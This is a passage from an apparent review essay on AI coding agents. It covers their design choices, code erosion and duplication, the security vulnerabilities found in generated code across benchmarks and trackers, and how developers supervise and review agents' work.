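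All three pass the obvious test of logging in and opening an invoice. Someone could write a test that restarts the server and checks whether the customer is still logged in, but only if they had already thought of the problem. Testing how easily the firm could change the design later is even harder, because no single run of the program shows that.

The best choice also depends on the firm's plans. A firm with 50 customers and one server might keep sessions in memory for years without trouble, but this is a mistake if it expects to add a second server before Christmas.

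A design mistake is harder to fix when more code relies on it. If 40 pages of the website read sessions directly from memory, moving the sessions means editing all 40, whereas if every page calls one function to get the session, only that function has to change. So a reviewer who can't tell where the sessions should be stored can still usefully ask how hard it would be to move them.

### Choices that nobody asked for

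*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents make many design choices that no one reviews as such. An agent can select a framework, a database and a login system within seconds and deliver them together, with no record of its reasons. Some choices come from the tool's templates or defaults. For example, the popular app builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all use the same combination of web technologies unless the user asks for something else.

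Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The first version only had to answer common questions, which it read from a file, and took 141 lines of code. The second had to return its answers in a fixed format; it stored nothing and took 472 lines. The third prompt listed three tools the chatbot could use, such as one for looking up an account, and Claude Code added a database and wrote 827 lines.

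The prompts asked for different abilities, so differences between the programs were to be expected. Konrad and colleagues present the demonstration as an illustration rather than proof. A better test would give an agent the same requirements in several wordings, repeat each wording many times, and measure how often the design changed for no good reason.

According to *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), developers improvise ways to get an agent to follow a design, such as adding a file that describes the architecture or leaving the agent to infer it from existing code. Konrad and colleagues want teams to record agents' design choices and use automatic checks to flag certain changes, such as a new database, for review.

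### The C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, describes the best-known attempt to have agents build a large program by themselves. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler in Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

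Carlini set the requirements, including that the compiler must support several kinds of processor and use no libraries except Rust's standard library. He also specified a few parts of the design, such as how the compiler should represent a program while optimising it. The agents worked out the rest of the design and chose their own tasks. One agent's job was to criticise the design and restructure the code.

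Carlini put most of his own effort into tests and feedback. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the files and the agents' compiler did the rest. If the system failed, the fault lay in the files that the agents' compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug.

The compiler had weaknesses that those tests did not cover. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. Carlini rated the compiler's source code as reasonable but far below an expert's. By the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features. He tried hard to fix several limitations but did not fully succeed. A poor design would be expected to cause such problems, but they might also reflect the limits of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

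### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig requires programmers to release memory by hand, while Rust prevents many memory errors automatically. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works for Anthropic, its owner, used an early version of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

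Sumner made the large design decisions. He chose Rust, decided to replace everything at once, and told the agents to keep the existing architecture so that his team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code. For each file, one agent then translated the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them.

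The agents still had some design work to do. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages, but Rust does not allow packages to depend on each other in a circle. Agents decided where to move the code that caused the circles. This design task had an unusually clear check, because the Rust compiler rejects any arrangement that still contains a circle.

The port passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, but Sumner's team later found 19 new faults. One came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded and none of the tests covered.

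By July, Claude Code was running on the new version of Bun. Willison (2026) confirmed this by having Claude Code print its Bun version, and noted that Bun had so far released the new version only for early testing.

### What these projects mean for new systems

In both projects, people could tell the agents precisely what the finished program should do. C has a written standard, and anyone can compare a new compiler with GCC. Bun already existed, so people could compare the new version with the old one. But a firm building a new customer website has no working version to compare the agent's with, and may not yet know what it wants.

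The product that OpenAI's agents built from an empty project is a closer comparison, but people set its structure too, including the fixed layers that every part had to follow. Lopopolo says that teams usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it from the start. So in all three projects people made at least some of the main design decisions, and none shows what agents would have produced without that help.

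The Bun port suggests that some decisions matter less than they used to. Mitchell Hashimoto, in a comment that Willison quotes, says that choosing a programming language used to lock a project in, but that Bun could now switch to almost any language in a week or two. If agents can undo a choice quickly, people have less reason to examine it beforehand.

Rewriting a system later can fix its code but not always its data. If a billing program never saved the tax rate on each invoice, an agent could rewrite the program overnight but couldn't recover the missing rates. People reviewing an agent's design should pay most attention to the data it keeps and to interfaces that other firms' programs use.

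### What happens when agents extend their own code

A good design makes later changes easier, so one way to judge agents as designers is to have them extend their own programs. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programs to build in stages. Each stage adds requirements, and the agent has to build on its earlier code. The requirements describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to structure the code.

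One task is to build a tool for searching code. At first it only has to search Python files, then JavaScript and C++ as well, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python rules throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it, while one that keeps each language's rules separate can add new languages without doing so.

Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They start from *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with every "if". Each function gets a weight:

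weight = CC × √(lines of code)

*Erosion* is then the share of the total weight in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and two functions of 25 lines each, both with a CC of 5. The weights are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.80.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240, and repeated nearly the same code for seven different options.

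No agent completed any of the 36 programs without a failed test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at only 14.8% of stages. That figure understates its performance, because a mistake the agent never repairs can also cause every later stage to fail. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only tests of the main features at each stage, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8%.

Telling agents to write better code reduced erosion but didn't make the programs more correct. With a list of bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it passed every test at only 9.2% of stages. For most models, the code started out cleaner and then got worse at about the same rate as without the instructions.

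Human projects scored much better. Orlanski and colleagues examined 473 open-source Python projects and found that erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents. It had risen over time in 53% of the human projects. The agents' erosion grew five times as fast per step, but the steps are hard to compare. Each agent step added a whole new set of features. For each human project, the researchers picked up to 30 saved changes at random from its history and counted the interval between two of them as a step, which could contain very little work or a great deal. The human projects were also different programs from the ones the agents built, so the experiment can't show how people would have done on the same tasks.

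The architecture that an agent starts with also matters. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes, one after another, to two versions of a web application. The agent added each business rule to an existing block of code in the version built with Spring, a common framework, while each rule became a separate function in the version built with OfficeFloor. Sagenschneider tried five ways of guiding the agent and repeated each ten times, for 6,000 changes in total.

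The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure, but how the agent spread that complexity through the code varied much more. On most measures of that spread, four of the kinds of guidance, such as asking for well-structured code, had 2.7 to 10 times as much effect on the Spring version as on the OfficeFloor version. So the choice of framework may already determine much of what an agent's later code will look like.

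Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor, but some of his results are unfavourable to it. The version with its complexity concentrated in fewer places did better on all his measures of comprehension, cost and time, yet SlopCodeBench counts that concentration as erosion. Erosion may be a warning sign, but neither experiment establishes that it makes software more expensive to maintain.

### Code that repeats existing code

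Agents also tend to write functions that the program already has. Carlini noticed this and assigned one of his 16 agents to merge duplicates. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure it in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get similar numbers even if their wording differs. For each pull request, they compared every new function with all the existing ones and recorded the highest similarity.

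The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, where 1 is the closest possible match. Both averages are low, so most pull requests probably did not copy anything outright, but agents had more pull requests in the middle and upper range. The result comes from one project, and agents may have worked on different kinds of tasks than people did.

Duplicates cause trouble when someone fixes only one of them. If a billing program rounds tax in two places and a developer corrects only the function for printed invoices, the website may still show a total that is one cent out. Huang and colleagues found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, less negative in tone than those on people's, and suspect that reviewers miss the duplication because the code looks plausible. Tone is weak evidence of that, though, since a reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be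 removed.

Agents may repeat code because they see only part of a large program. If so, reviewers would need to point agents to existing code more often as projects grow, and more often than they do for people. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found only weak support for this explanation, because reviewers of people's pull requests also pointed to existing code more often in larger projects.

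### Evidence from working projects

In everyday projects, people choose which tasks to give an agent and can correct the results, which may prevent some of this decay. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) followed 74 open-source Java projects for six months before and six months after they began using agents, and compared their changes with those in 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using agents.

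They counted *architectural smells*, which are patterns that make a system harder to change. Most were groups of components that depend on each other in a circle, so a change to one may force changes to the others. After projects adopted agents, the number of smells hardly changed (up 1.1%, p = 0.82), while the amount of code grew by 12.8%. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because there was more code, and Larsen and Moghaddam do not present the fall as an improvement.

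The quality of individual functions seems to decline more. Larsen and Moghaddam cite He and colleagues, who used a similar method on 806 projects that had adopted the Cursor coding tool. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Agents may therefore write messier functions without damaging the structure around them, at least while people still maintain that structure. Six months may be too short to tell, since structural problems often take longer to build up.

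The results also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a matched set from people, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers later reversed 6.1% of the changes made by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by Devin, and 11.5% of those by people. A reversal usually means that someone found a change to be faulty or unwanted, so these rates are weak evidence about designs that only slow later work. All five agents have changed a great deal since July 2025.

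### Whether design is the work left to people

Many programmers conclude from projects like these that design will be the main work left to them. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the agents' C compiler and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary, Lattner thinks AI automates implementation, which makes design and long-term care of software more important. Matt Webb, another programmer Willison quotes, thinks an agent will eventually solve almost any problem if it can keep trying. He argues that people need good libraries whose interfaces make the right way of doing something the easy way.

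One reason to doubt that agents can be left to design a system is that the facts behind a good design often exist only in people's heads. An agent adding customer login can't know about a second server if the owner has only mentioned it over lunch. Abrahamsson (2026), in *Context Before Code*, built two systems with AI and found that some architectural tasks kept requiring an engineer's decision. But an agent could ask about the firm's plans before choosing a design, so missing facts may be a weaker barrier than they seem.

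Training agents to design well is also hard, because the consequences of a design take so long to appear. SlopCodeBench suggests a way around this. A company could have one agent design a program and others extend it through a series of changes, then reward the first agent if the changes were correct and took little work. If this worked, the claim that design belongs to people would apply only to the agents of 2026.

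People seem to learn design judgement largely by programming, which is a more awkward problem for anyone who hopes to design systems while agents write the code. Sumner decided to replace all of Bun's code at once because he had previously translated a similar program by hand and concluded that doing it gradually was worse. He had also written the first version of Bun himself, which took a year. A beginner with the same agents would have had neither experience.

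Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is critical of the Bun rewrite. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he also recalls that Sumner used to throw himself into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve. Kelley thinks the engineering was mediocre but that Sumner learned a great deal, and he considers this the best way to improve.

That advice doesn't necessarily favour writing code by hand. With an agent, a beginner could build the customer website in three ways in one day, then restart the server and see which version logs everyone out. They might meet more design problems in a month than Sumner did in a year. But the agent might fix each problem before the beginner noticed it, as agents do with errors in an unfamiliar language. Researchers could test this by having new developers spend a year either writing most of their code or directing agents, then comparing the systems each group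 designs.

### A fair comparison of designs

Comparing agents' designs with people's would require a way to score a design by what happens to it later. Researchers could start with requests for new systems from real firms. An experienced engineer and an agent would each write a design for every request, and both could question the firm's staff. The same model would then turn both designs into working programs, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the result.

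Before anyone started designing, the firm would list 20 changes it might want over the next few years, such as adding a second server or a new tax rate, and the researchers would keep the list sealed. Sagenschneider also fixed his 60 changes in advance. Developers and agents who didn't know where a design came from would then make the changes in order. People working without agents should make some of the changes, in case agents' designs suit other agents better than they suit people.

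The main result would be the total cost of making all 20 changes correctly, including repairs to anything they broke. Suppose the difference between the logarithms of the two designs' costs has a standard deviation of 0.5 from one request to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in cost, the number of requests needed is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² ÷ (ln 1.2)² ≈ 59.

Two designs for each request and 20 changes to each design make 2,360 changes in total. Agents could make most of them at modest cost, but paying 59 experienced engineers to produce designs would be expensive.

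If the agents' designs took no more work to change, firms could reasonably delegate the design of similar systems. If they took more work only when a change depended on something the agent had never asked about, getting the agent to ask better questions would probably help more than using a more capable model. If an agent designed badly even when it had all the facts, someone with design experience would still need to check its work, and firms would have to keep training such people.

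## What goes wrong when generated code is not reviewed

The customer website can pass every test the firm has written and still show one customer's invoices to another. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading private data or logging in as somebody else. Ordinary tests check that customers can do what they need to, but rarely check what else a visitor can do. A vulnerability may therefore stay in working software until someone reads the code or attacks it.

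Discussions of AI-generated code often run together how many vulnerabilities it has, whether it has more than code written by people, and how many reach users because nobody looked. A simple formula shows how these are related:

vulnerabilities reaching users = changes × vulnerabilities per change × share that nobody catches

Agents could write safer code than people do and still leave users worse off, if they write more of it and nobody reviews it. Suppose a team writes 100 changes a month by hand, ten of them contain a vulnerability, and reviewers catch half of those, so five vulnerabilities reach users. If agents then write 300 changes a month, each half as likely to contain a vulnerability, and nobody reviews them, 15 vulnerabilities reach users.

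### Flaws that normal use doesn't reveal

DryRun Security, which sells code-scanning software, had three AI agents each build a racing game and a website for tracking children's allergies. The prompts didn't mention security. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, the company's scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests. DryRun profits from such findings, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

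One was a lack of *rate limiting*, the practice of refusing requests from a visitor who makes too many. If each customer logged in with a six-digit code, an attacker trying 100 codes a second could try all million possibilities in under three hours. A limit of five tries a minute would increase that to about 139 days. Every program in DryRun's test contained code for rate limiting, but no agent had connected it to the application. Customers who log in normally would never notice the problem, and a reviewer who skimmed the code might see the function and assume it was in use.

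Another flaw concerned login tokens, which a server signs with a secret key so that it can recognise them later. In the game, the agents wrote a spare key into the code. If the owner forgets to set a key, the server uses the spare, and anyone who has seen the code can sign a token and log in as any user. DryRun also found long-lived tokens that the owner could not revoke, even if they were stolen.

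The most widespread problem was missing checks on who was making a request. Suppose the address of an invoice page ends in 1041. If the server checks only that the visitor has logged in, a customer can change the number to 1042 and read someone else's invoice. This is another example of the intent gap, because someone who writes the prompt "let customers see their invoices" takes for granted that customers mustn't see anyone else's and leaves that out.

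AI tools have also introduced a flaw that programmers rarely produced by hand. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, warns that these tools often suggest packages that don't exist. Attackers watch for the invented names and publish harmful packages under them, so a developer or agent that installs one of these packages runs the attacker's code.

### How often agents write insecure code

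In the newest large test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. For each, they removed the code around the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Each vulnerability gave three tasks, 450 in all, in which the agent had to replace a function, a whole file or a large part of the program.

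The benchmark's task descriptions never mention security. One set of hidden tests checks whether the new code works, and another replays an attack against the running program. One kind of flaw the benchmark covers lets a specially made archive write files outside the folder it is unpacked into, even though the program unpacks ordinary archives correctly. The main score counts only code that both works and withstands the attack, because an empty program would withstand every attack without doing the task.

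| Benchmark and agent or model | Working code | Working and secure code | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, six agents from 2026 | 74–91% | 16–25% | at least 66% |

The best agent in the newest test, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and was secure for 25.1% of tasks. Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code. They almost never avoided weaknesses that depended on an unstated rule, such as who may read which invoice.

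Every task involves code where a known vulnerability arose, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so these scores do not measure how often ordinary code is vulnerable. Several of them work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model Qwen3.8-Max wrote the descriptions, helped write the tests and was also one of the models tested. Its score was in the middle of the group, so there is no obvious sign that this involvement helped it.

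Newer models have narrowed the gap between working and secure code on some tests. In BaxBench, models write small server applications, which testers then attack. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that in the benchmark's first results, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Published results cited in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) imply an attack success rate of about 35% for Claude Opus 4.5. A one-line reminder to follow good security practice lowers this to about 22%, and the model still produces nearly as many working programs.

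The security of generated code has improved less for changes to existing projects. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 such changes. In December 2025, the code generated for about 45% of its tasks worked but was insecure. Hints about the vulnerability did not solve the problem. When Kadam tested current models in 2026, the most capable still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

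Veracode, another company that sells code scanning, claims that the average model passed 62% of its security tests in October, up from 56% in July, and that the best passed 73% (Veracode, 2026). Most of the gain came from tests for *cross-site scripting*, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as code in another visitor's browser, although models still passed only 18% of those tests. The company tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise may reflect which models it chose. Its July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), notes that the tests covered models without the tools or reviewers that a working team might add.

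Security weaknesses are much less common in everyday code, partly because most changes have little to do with security. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a study of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub in which a scanner detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests from agents and found that 15.4% introduced at least one scanner warning.

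*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion, and found that 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is a net figure, so a pull request that fixes one vulnerability and adds another counts as unchanged. Silent pull requests that added vulnerabilities were as likely to be accepted as those that didn't, which suggests that the people who accepted them weren't screening for vulnerabilities.

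Scanner warnings are an imperfect measure too. Kadam found that techniques for making AI code more secure reduced warnings far more often than they increased the share of programs that both worked and withstood attack.

### Risky settings and exposed passwords

Besides source code, agents edit the files that control how a firm builds, publishes and runs a program. One line in these files can expose a whole system. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examined 16,112 changes to such files in 4,022 pull requests by Copilot, Claude Code and other agents. Two language models checked the added lines for *security smells*, which are patterns that suggest a risk without proving that anyone could exploit it.

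The models found 8,701 smells and flagged 38.9% of the pull requests.

| Kind of smell | Number | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned outside code | 7,160 | 82.3% | Fetching a component by a label that can later point to different code |
| Too much privilege | 835 | 9.6% | Running a program with full control of its machine |
| Exposed secrets | 294 | 3.4% | Writing a password or key into a file |
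| Weak settings | 163 | 1.9% | Leaving a debugging mode switched on |
| Open network access | 153 | 1.8% | Accepting connections from anywhere |
| Unencrypted traffic | 96 | 1.1% | Sending data that others on the network can read |

Suppose the billing firm's build file fetches a testing tool labelled "v4" from another project. The label is unpinned, meaning that whoever controls the project can later attach it to different code. If an attacker takes over the project, the firm's build machine will fetch and run the attacker's code, possibly with access to the firm's passwords. OWASP recommends instead naming one exact saved version, which nobody can replace. Most unpinned labels never cause harm, so a count of 7,160 is a poor measure of how many systems are in danger.

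Exposed secrets are rarer and more serious, and made up nearly all the smells that the models rated critical. Sakib and colleagues determined whether 272 of the 294 suspected secrets were real, and 74 (27.2%) were. Agents wrote the pull requests, but people can add their own changes to them, and people introduced 50 of the real secrets while agents introduced 24. This doesn't show that agents are more careful, because the counts aren't adjusted for how much code each wrote or how often each handled passwords.

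Only 14 of the 74 real secrets drew a warning. Security and review tools account for all 14, so apparently no human reviewer flagged any. Some reviewers may have removed a password without comment, but the low number suggests that review did little to catch secrets.

Sakib and colleagues checked the models' verdicts against human ones on 376 changes. About 9% of what the models flagged was a false alarm (a precision of 0.908), and they missed about 22% of what people considered a smell (a recall of 0.775). These figures measure agreement on what looks risky. A model can correctly flag something that looks like a password even if it doesn't open anything, which is why nearly three-quarters of the suspected secrets turned out not to be real. The study had no matching set of pull requests written by people, so the 38.9% can't show that agents are riskier than people.

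### Whether people write safer code

Benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities can't show whether agents write more secure code than people either. SusVibes uses only tasks for which human programmers had committed vulnerable code, so their original versions would all fail its security tests. An agent that gets 11.8% of the tasks right has done better than those programmers on those tasks, but this selection favours the agent, just as a set of tasks that agents had got wrong would unfairly favour people.

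*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Perry and colleagues (2023) in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into steering it produced fewer vulnerabilities. The experimenters didn't assign people to be sceptical, though, so the sceptics may simply have known more about security. The assistant was also several generations older than today's agents.

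*Vibe Coding*, in the Italian magazine Panorama, reports a more recent test in which 44 professionals did security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Some parts of their code worked better with Copilot, but the professionals were not significantly better at using security functions safely, and many did not notice that their solutions were insecure. This is less discouraging than Perry's result, because the test showed a lack of improvement rather than harm.

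*VibeGuard* (2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, claimed in December 2025 that AI-generated code has about 1.7 times as many issues as code written by people. This figure is often cited in the debate, but it covers issues of every kind. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't establish the ratio for exploitable vulnerabilities.

AI may also spread the same mistake to more programs. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same prompts, and 9 of the 17 kinds of vulnerability appeared in code from all three. The experiment was small and used another model, Claude Code, to look for the flaws. If the pattern holds more widely, an attacker who learns how one AI-written login page fails could try the same method on thousands of others, a risk that the flaw rate per program doesn't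 measure.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology look for cases in which AI-written vulnerabilities reached released software. They start from public security advisories, including *CVEs*, which are numbered entries in a worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Vibe Security Radar, their public tracker, works backwards from the repair:

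1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use the project's history to find which earlier commit wrote the faulty lines.
3. Search that earlier commit for signs of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address.
4. Have a language model study the fix and judge whether the AI-marked commit really caused the vulnerability.

For example, a fix to the billing website might add a check that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. If the project's history shows that the unprotected page came from a commit that lists Claude as co-author, the model assesses the case.

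Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity, from 46,831 advisories scanned. The monthly number rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Developers were also using agents more over those months, so the rise doesn't show that agents' code was getting worse.

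The count is probably far too low. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the researchers could trace, and developers can remove an AI tool's signature from a commit or use a tool that leaves none. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the Radar, cited OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people control through chat apps. It had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be largely vibe-coded, but his team could confirm AI's part in only about 20. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he said the true total is probably five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 800. His estimate assumes that most of OpenClaw's unsigned code also came from AI.

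Some entries may be wrong, because a project's history sometimes links a faulty line to a commit that only moved or reformatted it, and the model that checks the cases can make mistakes. A signature also doesn't prove that AI wrote the faulty line, since a person may have edited the code before committing it.

Zhao's team detected AI in 78 of 46,831 advisories, or 0.17%, but this is not AI's share of all vulnerabilities. Zhao warned that the remaining advisories could also involve AI-written code that his team was unable to detect.

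### Flaws in released software

OpenClaw's advisories show how small mistakes can defeat a protection the owner has set up. An owner can list the people allowed to give the assistant commands. For commands sent through the chat app Feishu, OpenClaw checked the list against a person's display name as well as their fixed ID, so attackers could pass the check by changing their display name to an ID on the list. In the Synology Chat version, an empty list let in anyone who could send OpenClaw a message, though an owner would reasonably expect it to refuse everyone. The Radar links both flaws to Claude Code.

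The Radar also lists a critical flaw in Anchorr, a program that works with the chat service Discord. An ordinary Discord user could plant text that ran as code in one of Anchorr's menus and sent all of the program's secrets back to that user. In MyTube, someone who had not logged in could register a *passkey*, a login method that replaces a password, and gain an administrator's powers.

Some failures are ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a large study of AI-written commits, found that GitHub Copilot had added code with undefined variables to librealsense, a popular camera library. The code caused an error when it ran.

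These cases show that AI-linked flaws reached public software, but not that the code went unreviewed, because a commit can identify its author without showing whether anyone else read the code. Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that vulnerabilities like those his team found lead to breaches, but the Radar's entries describe what attackers could do without reporting whether any attack took place.

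The widely discussed leak of Claude Code's source code is weaker evidence of the harm from unreviewed generated code than it first appears. On 31 March 2026, a security researcher noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published about 512,000 lines of the code. *VibeGuard* presents the leak as a consequence of vibe coding, since people at Anthropic had described the product as almost entirely AI-written. But the immediate cause was a packaging setting that failed to exclude a file, made worse by a known bug in Bun. *VibeGuard*'s account doesn't establish that an agent wrote the setting or that nobody checked it.

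### The comparison that would decide it

Defenders of AI-generated code reply that human code has always had vulnerabilities, and that people miss them too, as they missed Heartbleed for two years. AI can also repair flaws. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* describes how Copilot introduced a risk that an attacker could run commands in hysteria2, an open-source project. A later commit made with Copilot's help removed the risk.

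Justin Cappos, a New York University professor, helped shape a US government competition for AI security tools. He says in NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection* that the tools found and fixed complex vulnerabilities better than expected, but he also calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk". Sorting through those reports takes time that people could spend reviewing code.

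A fair account would count the old vulnerabilities that AI removes as well as the new ones it adds. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches public security fixes for signs of coding agents, but treats the matches only as candidates, because a tool's name on a commit doesn't prove who wrote the fix. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes a public catalogue, similar to the CVE system, that would link flaws to model versions and kinds of prompt. Combined with records of where code came from, the catalogue could help researchers find the same flaw in many projects.

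Neither would show what people would have written instead. To find that out, researchers could take ordinary requests from several firms, chosen before anyone knew which would lead to vulnerabilities, and randomly assign each to a professional programmer or an agent. They would send a random half of the agent's changes to a human reviewer and accept the other half unread. All the changes would go through the same automated checks. Security specialists would attack the finished programs without knowing who or what had written them, and count the vulnerabilities by severity.

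Comparing the human and agent versions before review would show which had more vulnerabilities. Comparing the agent's reviewed and unreviewed changes would show how many vulnerabilities reached users because nobody reviewed the code. If 10% of programmers' changes had a vulnerability, the researchers would need about 680 changes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 15% in the agent's changes. Detecting smaller differences, or differences in rare but disastrous flaws, would take many more changes.

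StrongDM's rule against human review would do little harm to security if reviewed changes turned out no safer than unread ones, and the firm could use the reviewers' time to improve its tests. But if review caught many of the serious vulnerabilities, it would be hard to justify skipping it for software that handles money or private data, even if agents made fewer mistakes per change than people.

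## Whether people can supervise agents that write faster than they read

A firm that wants a person to review every change has to make time for it. An agent might take five minutes to write a change to the billing program that a colleague needs half an hour to read, and one developer can run several agents at once. Supervising also involves more than reading code, and a few minutes spent on the plan may save an hour of review.

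### What a supervisor does

Park and colleagues started from a framework that Sheridan, an automation researcher, developed for people who supervise autopilots and industrial robots. It has five stages:

1. Plan: decide on the goals, the limits and the overall approach.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions the machine can follow.
3. Monitor: watch whether the machine is doing what it should.
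4. Intervene: change the instructions or take more direct control.
5. Learn: think over what happened, to plan better next time.

A supervisor who changes the instructions goes back to teaching. Once satisfied with the result, the supervisor goes on to learning and then to the next plan.

The 19 developers whom Park and colleagues observed also drew diagrams of how they supervise agents. The researchers turned Sheridan's five stages into seven by comparing these diagrams with the sessions.

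| Sheridan | With a coding agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, and the first Teach | Plan | Developers write the plan in ordinary language, so the agent can act on it directly |
| Monitor | Monitor and Wait | Developers often leave a long run alone and do something else |
| Monitor | Review | Judging the finished work became a separate stage |
| Intervene, and later Teach | Teach or Manual Fix | Developers send the agent a correction or edit the code themselves |
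| Learn | Update Assets | Lessons go into files that the agent reads on later tasks |

Developers may go through these stages more than once. They revise a plan, often with criticism from an agent, until they are satisfied with it. During a run they switch between watching and waiting, and if they see a fundamental problem they stop the agent and plan again. Every correction requires another review, whether developers fix the code themselves or send the correction to the agent for another run.

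Park and colleagues also studied 102 Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. In the first 30, they marked 1,114 passages about supervising agents, of which 33% concerned review and 7% monitoring. People post about what bothers them, so these percentages don't measure how developers spend their time. The developers who drew diagrams had seen Sheridan's framework first, and this may have made their stages resemble his.

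### Shortcuts in review

Developers also emphasized review most when they could describe oversight in their own words. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the result, but most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked.

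The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Watching also helped less than one might expect. One developer found that redirecting an agent mid-run didn't get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Planning was hard because developers couldn't tell in advance how much they needed to tell an agent. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write code for exactly that trip, whereas a good programmer would add a setting for the length of the break.

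Review was slow because the code was unfamiliar. A developer who wanted to change something like a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to do it. An agent that fixes one problem may also change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to reread everything after each correction.

To keep up, the developers relied on rules of thumb. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four, each of which could fail on the billing program.

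| Rule of thumb | How it could fail |
|---|---|
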